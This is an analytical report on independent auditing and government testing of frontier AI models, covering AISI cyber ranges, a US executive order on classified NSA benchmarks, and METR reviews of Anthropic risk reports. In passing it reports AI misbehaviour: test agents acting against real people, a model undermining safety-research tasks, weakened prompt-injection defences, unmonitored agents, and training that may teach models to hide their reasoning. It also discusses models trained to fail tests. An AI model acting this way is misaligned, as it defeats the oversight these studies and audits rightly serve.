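Testing a model once, before release, leaves out most of what the developer does. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors examine the whole company, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally. They would check the company's safety claims and judge its practices against outside standards. To do this, they would need to see confidential material such as training records and to interview staff.

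They would also have to tell readers how far to trust the result. The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels". At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mostly cover one system. At level 2, they see more confidential material, take less of it on trust and look at risks across the company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. The researchers recommend level 1 for every developer whose models are within about a year of the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

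By that standard, AISI's work on Mythos Preview would probably be level 1. AISI tested one model carefully and didn't try to establish whether Anthropic was telling the truth about anything else.

Under the proposal, auditors would also state the assumptions behind their conclusions, and a conclusion would lapse when any of its assumptions stopped being true. Mythos Preview is a good argument for this, because a company relying on AISI's April results would have had outdated information by May, although the model's name was the same.

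Under the proposal from Brundage and colleagues, full audit reports would go to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public might get only a summary or a redacted version, so the evaluations would not be fully open. Brundage and colleagues think publication alone isn't enough, because developers have good reasons to keep many details confidential and interpreting them takes expertise. They are probably right, but the public would then have to trust the auditor instead of checking the work. Several of the listed authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably gain from more demand for it.

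### Goodwill, money and time

Outside testers depend on the companies they test. Developers usually grant access to confidential information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A tester that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. Developers' willingness to give access also varies from place to place. In its article on the May retest, The Decoder reported that Anthropic was apparently withholding Mythos Preview from the EU, while Britain's testers had already been given two versions of it.

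This also weakens the claim about comparability. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range, and AISI has published results on it for three models, all OpenAI's. AISI expects to test other companies' models, but until it does, nobody can use Zero Energy to compare OpenAI with its rivals.

Supporters reply that this is a reason to make access routine. If governments bought AI only from audited companies, and insurers wanted audits before offering cover, a developer that refused an audit would lose business. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a friendly auditor. A standard audit would also partly fix the unravelling argument, because outsiders would notice if one company hadn't published an audit and all its rivals had.

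Money raises a similar problem, because a private auditor whose income comes from the companies it audits has a reason to go easy on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial ties, that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that somebody urgently look for other ways to pay auditors. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. This precedent shows that auditing can be reformed, but the reform came only after serious failures and required a new law. Taxpayer-funded testers like AISI avoid this conflict of interest.

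Outsiders also get less time with the model than the developer does. The best way to make up for this is to prepare the tests beforehand. AISI took five months to prepare Zero Energy and four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra on it. Preparation helps less with elicitation, because a new model may need different tools or prompts to do its best, and testers can't work those out before they have access to it. A rushed outsider is therefore more likely to underestimate a model than to overestimate it. If a model succeeds at an outsider's test, that is strong evidence that it has the capability, but a failure after a few days' work is only weak evidence that it is safe.

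When more organisations run tests, there are also more places where a test can go wrong. In July, AISI's agents acted against real people and organisations during testing. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. It has since tightened that access, introduced live monitoring of its tests and reconsidered how it designs them. It published these changes so that other testers could learn from them.

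## The case for classified government testing of cyber capabilities

Because Zero Energy is a mock network, AISI can publish its results without exposing anyone's real systems. Governments also want to know what a model could do to a real military network, but publishing a detailed answer would help attackers.

In the United States, Executive Order 14409 gives the leading role in testing AI models' cyber capabilities to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The order classifies the testing process but doesn't explain why, so anyone defending the secrecy has to rely on officials' remarks, the order's terms and general knowledge of computer security.

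### Real networks and unreported flaws

In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours (Defense One, 2026). No public range could have produced that result. This is a politician's account of a conversation, and it leaves out what help Mythos had and whether anybody was defending the systems. But if it is roughly right, it is evidence about how the model would do against well-defended networks, which AISI couldn't determine in April.

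Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA is using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks. The NSA is also evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Publishing the details would show America's enemies where to attack American networks and which weaknesses to repair in their own.

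Intelligence agencies also know of software flaws that they haven't reported to anyone, sometimes because they use them for spying. An agency could give a model the flawed software and see whether it finds the flaw. The model is unlikely to have seen the answer in training, because nobody has published it. If the model succeeded, the agency would also learn that an enemy with a similar model could find the flaw, which is a good reason to get it fixed. Publishing the task would ruin the test and endanger everyone who runs the software.

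These are strong reasons to keep the tasks and detailed results secret, but weaker reasons to hide the overall finding. Warner disclosed one such finding in a sentence without telling attackers how to repeat it.

### Keeping the threshold secret

A published threshold would let developers aim just below it. Suppose the NSA announced that a model becomes a covered frontier model when it solves 60 of 100 tasks. A company that wanted to avoid a review could stop training its model on security work once the model solved 59. If the company also knew the tasks, it could train the model to fail them while keeping the model's skill at similar ones.

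A detailed threshold would also reveal the NSA's fears to foreign governments. If it specified a particular kind of power-station controller, attackers would know to target that kind first.

But secret tasks would prevent much of this even if the threshold were public. OpenAI publishes the wording of its Critical threshold, but nobody can tell from it which systems OpenAI's experts will ask a model to attack. The NSA could publish an equally general threshold. Companies also have less reason to dodge the threshold if the scheme really is voluntary, because they can decline to take part.

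Secrecy makes planning harder for honest developers. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public won't get the usual chance to comment on a federal standard.

The administration apparently wants developers to know something about the benchmark. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a process "against which industry may assess their models". Companies can hardly do that without learning something about the tasks or the scoring, and the more they learn, the more easily they can game the threshold.

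### Secrecy in return for access

A government test may involve much more than running the model. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies could face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A developer has good reason not to answer if its rivals might read the answers. A guarantee of secrecy should therefore get the government more information.

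One deal suggests that a company will work with the NSA on suitable terms even while fighting another part of the government. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that Anthropic and the government were finalising a classified contract to preserve the NSA's access to Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain threat. According to officials, the contract would keep the NSA from using the model on Americans' data and left out the Pentagon's demand to use Anthropic's technology for "any lawful use". But this was a contract to supply a product, and a company might still refuse to let the NSA inspect how it made the product.

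AISI publishes findings, and developers still give it early access to their models with the cyber filters off. This counts against the argument for classified testing, since secrecy evidently isn't necessary for a useful test. However, companies might tell the NSA things they wouldn't tell AISI.

Keeping test information secret also depends on the government's own security. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive model details and cyber-threat data could become targets. Secrecy may not reassure foreign developers, either. Ropes & Gray expects that giving a model to an American intelligence agency could raise national security concerns in a developer's home country.

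### A head start for defenders

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, has argued for a head start. According to CyberScoop, he told a security conference that America and its allies are "buying time for our systems to become more secure". He added that anyone who falls behind will find it much harder to catch up.

Suppose a new model can find a flaw in the records software that hundreds of hospitals use. If everyone gets the model on the same day, criminals can start looking for the flaw immediately. The software's maker has to find it too, then write a fix, test it and persuade every hospital to install it. Meanwhile, criminals can attack any hospital that hasn't installed it. If the maker gets the model a month early, many hospitals could have the fix before criminals start looking for the flaw.

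The executive order directs the Treasury to lead the creation of a clearinghouse where the government and companies can coordinate their search for flaws, confirm what they find and distribute patches. It also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

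This is probably the most persuasive argument for the order, but it supports restricting access to the model and to details of the flaws more than it supports secret testing. AISI published Mythos Preview's scores in April, and the few companies with access to the model still had their head start.

The head start also ends when a model that anyone can download, such as a successor to Moonshot's Kimi K3, catches up. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the American arrangement "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3". The arrangement depends on developers who want to cooperate with the US government.

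### What the executive order provides

Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to create the tests and an arrangement with developers. These were the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult other officials, including the director of NIST, CAISI's parent body.

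Under clause 3(a), the departments must "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. The word "maintain" presumably allows them to change the tests as models improve. The process must include a threshold for designating a covered frontier model, and the departments share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The clause then assigns "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other War Department representatives. NIST's director, whom the departments had to consult on the design, is not on this list.

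Read literally, "such a determination" means the choice of threshold. Defense One interprets the clause to mean that the NSA's director also decides which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it the same way and criticises giving one official both jobs. This reading is probably right in practice, because the clause names nobody else to make the decision.

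Clause 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework, designed with developers, under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". This access is subject to requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property protection and safeguards against insider misuse, and to limits on use and disclosure. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the order contains no criteria for choosing them.

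The text counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. Journalists have sometimes described the 30 days as a period before public release, as in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). A draft that Trump abandoned in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government (clause 5(c)). A developer therefore couldn't rely on the order alone to challenge a designation or get compensation for a leak, though it might have rights under a separate contract.

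### One imaginary model

Imagine an American company, Lodestar, is developing Heron, a model that customers will be able to use through Lodestar's servers but not download. Lodestar plans to release Heron to trusted partners on 31 March and to the public on 30 April.

In February, Lodestar asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model, and government testers run the classified benchmark. If Heron scored below the threshold, the procedure would end and Lodestar could proceed with its release. But Heron scores above it, and the NSA's director, after consulting the other officials, designates it a covered frontier model. Lodestar might not learn what Heron did to cross the threshold, because officials share assessments only as they think appropriate.

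The government's access can start on 1 March, 30 days before the partners get the model. Officials might use the month to test Heron against government networks and report any flaws it finds in commercial software to the clearinghouse. Meanwhile, Lodestar and the government agree on the partners, perhaps an electricity company, a bank and the maker of the hospital records software.

On 31 March the partners get Heron and start looking for flaws in their own systems. The order doesn't specify how long they must have it before its public release. Under Lodestar's schedule they have 30 days, so the public gets Heron 60 days after the government did.

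Lodestar can formally refuse at any stage. The order would give officials no power to stop Heron's release, even if they thought it was too dangerous. It also provides no appeals process if Lodestar thinks the testers have made a mistake. Senators have asked the administration about appeals and whether independent experts will take part, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

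### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The article also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it.

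The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official answered that calling something unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Semafor asked the White House why it was keeping the document private and got no response.

The next day, officials went through the document with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, so the companies have essentially had to rely on memory. Most of what the public knows about the contents comes from unnamed people who heard about the meetings, many of them quoted in the 4 August article Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Their accounts add a good deal to the order:

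| | Text of the order | Press accounts of the framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | cyber capability at a classified threshold | closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | no mention | excluded |
| Version to submit | models "under development" may qualify | as close to public release as possible |
| Reviewers | NSA's director makes the determination after consulting others | officials from several offices |
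| Security | requirements left to the framework | high-security storage, detailed access logs, limits on which employees have access |
| Trusted partners | government and developer choose together | still unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

The reported definition of a covered model is vague. Axios' sources said the framework didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. One source described the government's approach as telling companies that they know when they are making a new frontier model. The classified benchmark may make the definition more precise, but companies planning a release first need to know whether to ask for a review.

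When the government asks for nearly finished models, it tests something close to what the public will get, so the result is less likely to be out of date at release. But if testers find a serious problem, the developer has less time to fix it.

The arguments for secret tests barely apply to this document. Rules about storage and access logs don't describe any software flaws, and publishing them wouldn't help a developer cheat on the benchmark. The government could remove any sensitive passages and release the rest.

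As far as is publicly known, it has not done so. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", but he didn't disclose whether any developer had provided an unreleased one. In September a White House official told Axios that the administration was still working with industry on implementation. The framework had still not been published on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

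### Overlap with CAISI

CAISI was already testing unreleased models by agreement with their developers. A company might now have to prepare the same model for two government testers and answer many questions twice.

In his *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, and he also praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise". He worried that the government would push CAISI aside when the NSA took on its new role.

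The administration's fact sheet doesn't mention CAISI, but the order does require consultation with NIST's director on the design of the tests. Tom's Hardware lists NIST among the agencies that would build the benchmark, which goes further than the order's text.

A defender of the order could reasonably reply that the agencies measure different things. CAISI can compare models on common tasks and publish the scores, and the NSA can test them against targets it can't describe publicly. The overlap might be useful, because one agency could catch the other's mistakes. But that depends on CAISI continuing to test the most capable American models, and on the two agencies comparing their results.

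### How voluntary the arrangement is

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps made the framework "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the arrangement involuntary licensing and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements.

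The administration's fact sheet says that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing and that Trump is working "hand-in-hand with American industry". It denies that the administration picks winners and losers. Forlini reports that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the company's models became available again. Officials also approved OpenAI's broad release of GPT-5.6 within two weeks of the limited preview.

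The text supports the administration's description of the framework as voluntary, because clause 3(c) stops officials from using section 3 to create a licensing system. But the Commerce Department could still block a release using its separate power over exports. Companies will consider what happened to Fable when deciding whether to volunteer their next models.

Still, the June cases are only indirect evidence about the framework, which the White House didn't complete until August. They don't show how the government would treat a company that turned down a review, and Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

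Companies that sell to the government have another reason to agree. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The summary of *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes tech giants pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asks whether officials could use the review period to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. Officials wouldn't need to threaten anyone openly, since a large supplier would understand the risk of being the only company to refuse.

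After Anthropic declined to relax its restrictions on some military uses of its models, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The dispute was not about pre-deployment testing, but it showed suppliers that refusing a government customer can hurt their business, even if the NSA wants to use their models.

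Some critics want Congress to put the government's powers into law. Conner would let a president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but would require disclosure and a right to go to court. Representative Lori Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight of advanced AI under civilian leadership, according to Fortune (2026).

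## How much a developer's own report tells outsiders

As long as the NSA keeps its results classified, outsiders such as banks and hospitals must judge the danger of a new American model mostly from the developer's system card, plus any test results AISI has published. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview has 244 pages, and its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319, but even a long card can leave out details needed to interpret a score. Brundage and colleagues argue that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

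### Eight details behind a score

Suppose a company announces that its new model failed to complete a simulated attack on an office network. To know how reassuring that is, a reader needs eight more details:

| Detail | What might have happened |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks | The network was much better defended than the ones criminals usually attack. |
| Model version | The model refused to try, and a jailbreak would have changed its answer. |
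| Elicitation | The model lacked a scanning tool that any hacker can download. |
| Number of attempts | The company tried once and the model was unlucky. |
| Token budget | The model ran out of tokens two steps from the end. |
| Human baseline | Most professional hackers would also have failed. |
| Uncertainty | The result is compatible with anything from a hopeless model to a fairly good one. |
| Threshold | The company had already decided that getting halfway would be dangerous, and the model got halfway. |

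The company knows nearly all of this, because its staff had to choose the settings and record the runs. Publishing most of it would also take little effort and be safe, with the tasks themselves as the main exception. An attacker learns nothing useful from knowing, for example, that a company made ten attempts with 100 million tokens each.

A single setting can change a score a lot. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's newest models at the time scored roughly 11.5% on a hard coding benchmark at low reasoning effort and 30.9% at the maximum. A company could truthfully publish the lower score to look harmless or the higher one to attract customers. Anthropic's card gives the effort setting and says that most coding scores are averages of five trials, so readers can tell how the scores were produced. It also says that rivals' scores come from the rivals' own cards and that Anthropic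 did not rerun the tests. Some of the gap between Fable 5 and its competitors could therefore come from differences in how the companies ran the tests.

### Two failures and ten failures

The number of attempts is the easiest detail to leave out, and leaving it out can make a result almost meaningless.

If a model completes a cyber range in 30% of attempts, a company that tries twice will see no success almost half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The chance of seeing no success falls to 17% after five attempts and 3% after ten. A company that tried twice and a company that tried ten times could both truthfully write that the model "did not complete the range", but only the second would have learned much about whether the model can complete it.

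A reader usually has to estimate the model's true success rate from the published result. Statisticians express the uncertainty in that estimate as a 95% confidence interval. For three successes in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate at the bottom of that range would do that well or better only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a rate at the top would do that badly or worse only 2.5% of the time.

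When AISI first ran Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the model finished the range in three of ten attempts. This proves that it can finish the range, but ten attempts are too few to show whether an attacker should expect to succeed once in fourteen tries or twice in three.

Failures are even harder to interpret. If a model fails both of two attempts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from zero to 84%. If it fails all ten attempts, the interval still reaches 31%, and a model with a success rate near that would be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

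More attempts narrow the interval slowly, and 30 successes in 100 attempts would still leave it between 21% and 40%. A run on a long range can take many hours, so it is understandable that testers stop at ten, but it is harder to see why a company would omit the number of attempts from its report.

### Publishing the best of several tries

A company can also make a model look better than it is by testing several versions and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking visitors which of two answers they prefer. A few companies could test several private variants of a model there before release and retract the scores they didn't want. The researchers identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

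Suppose a company tests five equally capable variants of a model on the same cyber range, giving each ten attempts with a 30% chance of completing the range each time. Each variant will succeed three times on average. If the company then picks the variant with the most successes, that variant will have succeeded 4.7 times on average, and the difference is due to luck. There is a 56% chance that at least one of the five will succeed five times or more. With 27 variants, there is a 73% chance that at least one will succeed six times or more.

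If the company would rather look safe, it can publish the result from the unluckiest of the five variants, which will succeed only 1.4 times on average. By choosing which result to publish, the company can shift the expected score between 1.4 and 4.7 without changing the model or writing anything false.

The company can easily remedy this by stating how many variants it tested, publishing all the scores, or giving the winner ten fresh attempts and publishing that score instead. The winner would average three successes in the fresh attempts, because its earlier luck wouldn't affect them.

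The study shows that large developers will select scores this way when a ranking matters to them and the rules allow it. But Chatbot Arena measures popularity, and the study isn't evidence that any company has done the same with its cyber scores.

Companies also choose which benchmarks to report. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor on MRCR, a test of how well a model keeps track of long texts. Anthropic said it had kept the result in the system card "for scientific honesty" but was phasing the benchmark out because it relies on tricks that people don't meet in ordinary use. That may be a good reason, but once Anthropic drops the benchmark, readers won't be able to see whether the decline continued.

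### Studies of system cards

Several groups have studied what developers' reports contain. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is the most detailed recent study of a single card. Michael Riegler led the analysis at the Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the Norwegian research institute Simula. His team compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They did not test the models, and could not have done so through the normal service at the time, because Anthropic had shut both down after the US government's export order.

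The team found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, which are the scores that attract the most attention. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or its own evaluation methods. Others needed very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't select.

Simula also complained that Anthropic disclosed bad news quietly, under a reassuring headline. Anthropic included in the card AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which means working against attempts to test its behaviour. Anthropic also disclosed that the new model and its safeguards were worse at blocking prompt injection, in which somebody hides malicious instructions in material the model reads, and that the model's handling of self-harm had declined.

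Few people will read all 319 pages, so most will remember the headline. Whether it is too reassuring is partly a matter of taste. Anthropic deserves some credit for including the unflattering result in the card, because Simula could not have made the criticism without it.

Simula also found that Anthropic had built in a safeguard that makes the model worse at advanced work without explicitly notifying users. An outsider who reran one of Anthropic's tests on the public model might therefore get a lower score and not know whether Anthropic had exaggerated or the safeguard had interfered.

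Simula found similar problems with reproducibility in Anthropic's cards and the other companies' cards, and comparable declines in safety in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about contamination and about how its models compared with rivals' models, although it had stopped disclosing some details of contaminated training data.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is much broader in scope. For the first edition, in 2023, researchers wrote 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency, covering topics such as the data, labour and computing power that went into a model. They scored ten companies using public information and let the companies contest their scores. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and 14 did. Some reports contained previously unpublished information, so being scored evidently encouraged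 some companies to disclose more.

After that improvement, the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Some of the drop may be due to the researchers adding new indicators and scoring some companies for the first time. The index also covers much besides testing, so a company could score well while saying little about how it ran a particular cyber test.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its designers wanted developers to use it as a checklist. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing for the rest.

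*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked. All three fell short in providing example test questions and in describing the full elicitation conditions.

The first weakness has an obvious excuse, because a sample question about biological weapons could leak into training data or teach someone something dangerous. A company could avoid both risks by publishing a harmless question of the same type. The excuse doesn't apply to the missing details about elicitation, such as tools, prompts and number of attempts. The comparison was a little unfair to the companies, which wrote their reports before the standard existed. Still, all three reports would have been better if each company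 had copied the others' best habits, and no company would have had to reveal any kind of detail that a competitor hadn't already revealed about its own tests.

### The dispute over Mythos Preview and Firefox

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, one of the most repeated figures was that the model could turn bugs in the Firefox browser into a fully working exploit 72% of the time, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Many people took this to mean that Mythos Preview could break into Firefox in roughly three out of four tries.

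The details in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) support a much narrower claim. The model attacked a test setup that imitated Firefox 147 but lacked some of the browser's important defences. When it succeeded, it nearly always used the same two bugs, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the rate of full success fell from 72% to 4.4%.

Critics who cite the 4.4% to dismiss the 72% as hype go too far. Recognising which bugs are worth exploiting is part of an attacker's skill, and an attacker needs only one that works. Even without the two bugs it relied on most, Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 had done with them available. The evidence supports the claim that the new model was much better at writing exploits, but not that it was 72 times better, because so much of the difference depended on those two bugs.

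Anthropic also published the 4.4% figure. A company writing pure advertising would have left it out, and outsiders would then have had no way to correct the popular account. Still, the correction reached far fewer people than the 72% figure did.

In a later card, Anthropic lists Firefox 147 among the tests on which Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model. The two bugs have been fixed for some time, and newer models may have been trained on text about them. Each new score therefore needs the same breakdown as the first, with and without the two bugs.

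Claims about newly discovered bugs are harder for readers to judge than a score on a fixed test. A developer can't responsibly publish the details of a flaw before someone fixes it, so readers at first have little more than a total. To interpret it, they need to know how many of the reports a person checked, how the developer chose them, and how many the software's maintainers later confirmed.

Suppose a company says its model has found 2,000 serious flaws. Its experts check 200 of them, chosen at random, and find that 180 are real. The 95% interval for the share of real flaws is then about 85% to 94%, so the model has probably found between 1,700 and 1,880 real flaws. That would be a solid claim, even though nobody had checked the other 1,800 reports. But if the experts had chosen the 200 reports that looked most promising, readers could infer very little about the rest from the 90% rate.

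Some outside researchers reported that much smaller open models could find many of the Mythos bugs. Yann LeCun had this sort of result in mind when he dismissed the excitement. How much the result proves depends on what the smaller models were given, because spotting a mistake in a page of code that a person has already picked out is far easier than finding it in an entire browser. A comparison is fair only if both models start with the same code and hints, and the researchers count the false alarms.

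The tests by AISI and XBOW did more to settle the argument than Anthropic's system card did, because the card couldn't persuade people who suspected the company of choosing tasks that suited its product.

### What METR saw that readers did not

Outsiders can rarely measure how much a public report leaves out, because the people who have seen the private version usually can't discuss it. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* are a partial exception. The report has a redacted public version and a fuller internal one, and METR read the internal version and published its opinion.

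*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the first of the reviews, concerns the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer never intended. The reviews are not about hacking, but Anthropic decided what to withhold under the same policy that would apply to a report on cyber capabilities.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

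Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version could therefore have reached METR's overall conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much. That error would become serious with a more capable model, because the company would then have to depend on its monitoring.

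This is only one comparison, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal report and couldn't check it against anything else. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check before publication. So Anthropic let METR tell the public that the hidden material was less flattering than the published material, which a company intent on protecting its image would have tried to prevent.

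In November METR published a second comparison, based on much more evidence, about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public report said that the speed-up was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that a true figure above two was plausible.

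METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was therefore accurate, but most readers would have taken it to mean well below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider who had read only the public sentence would have had little reason to suspect this.

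METR had unusually good access for this work. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and let it talk to researchers who could explain them. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so it relied on Anthropic's records.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times as fast, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

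METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave readers a conclusion, its uncertainty and a fair account of why it was uncertain, but little of the evidence. The evaluators say that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic says it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

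Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own. His reason for secrecy is serious, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors speed up theirs, which might make the whole field more dangerous. But a company would also want to keep this information secret for commercial reasons, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a particular redaction. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

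Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redacted information from any of the four companies was important to its conclusions. This statement helps readers judge how much the redactions matter. In its March review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed its public and non-public evidence separately, so a sceptical reader could ignore the non-public evidence and see what was left.

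Private review can improve the public report. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the automated research section in Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February. The updated review accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

### What developers reveal about themselves

The public reports still contain many facts that no customer or outside tester could have discovered.

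The August Risk Report is a good example. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a summary for security professionals, highlights an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program meant to catch dangerous requests. Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and after disclosing it, the company judged the past risk that its models would help people make known chemical or biological weapons to be higher than it had thought. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It was less confident than before in its conclusion about automated research, partly because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

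The headings in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary by an outside blogger, point to other things Anthropic disclosed that nobody could have learned by using its models. During training, Anthropic had repeatedly exposed its models' written reasoning to pressure from grading, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. It had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run. It had also let some unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring.

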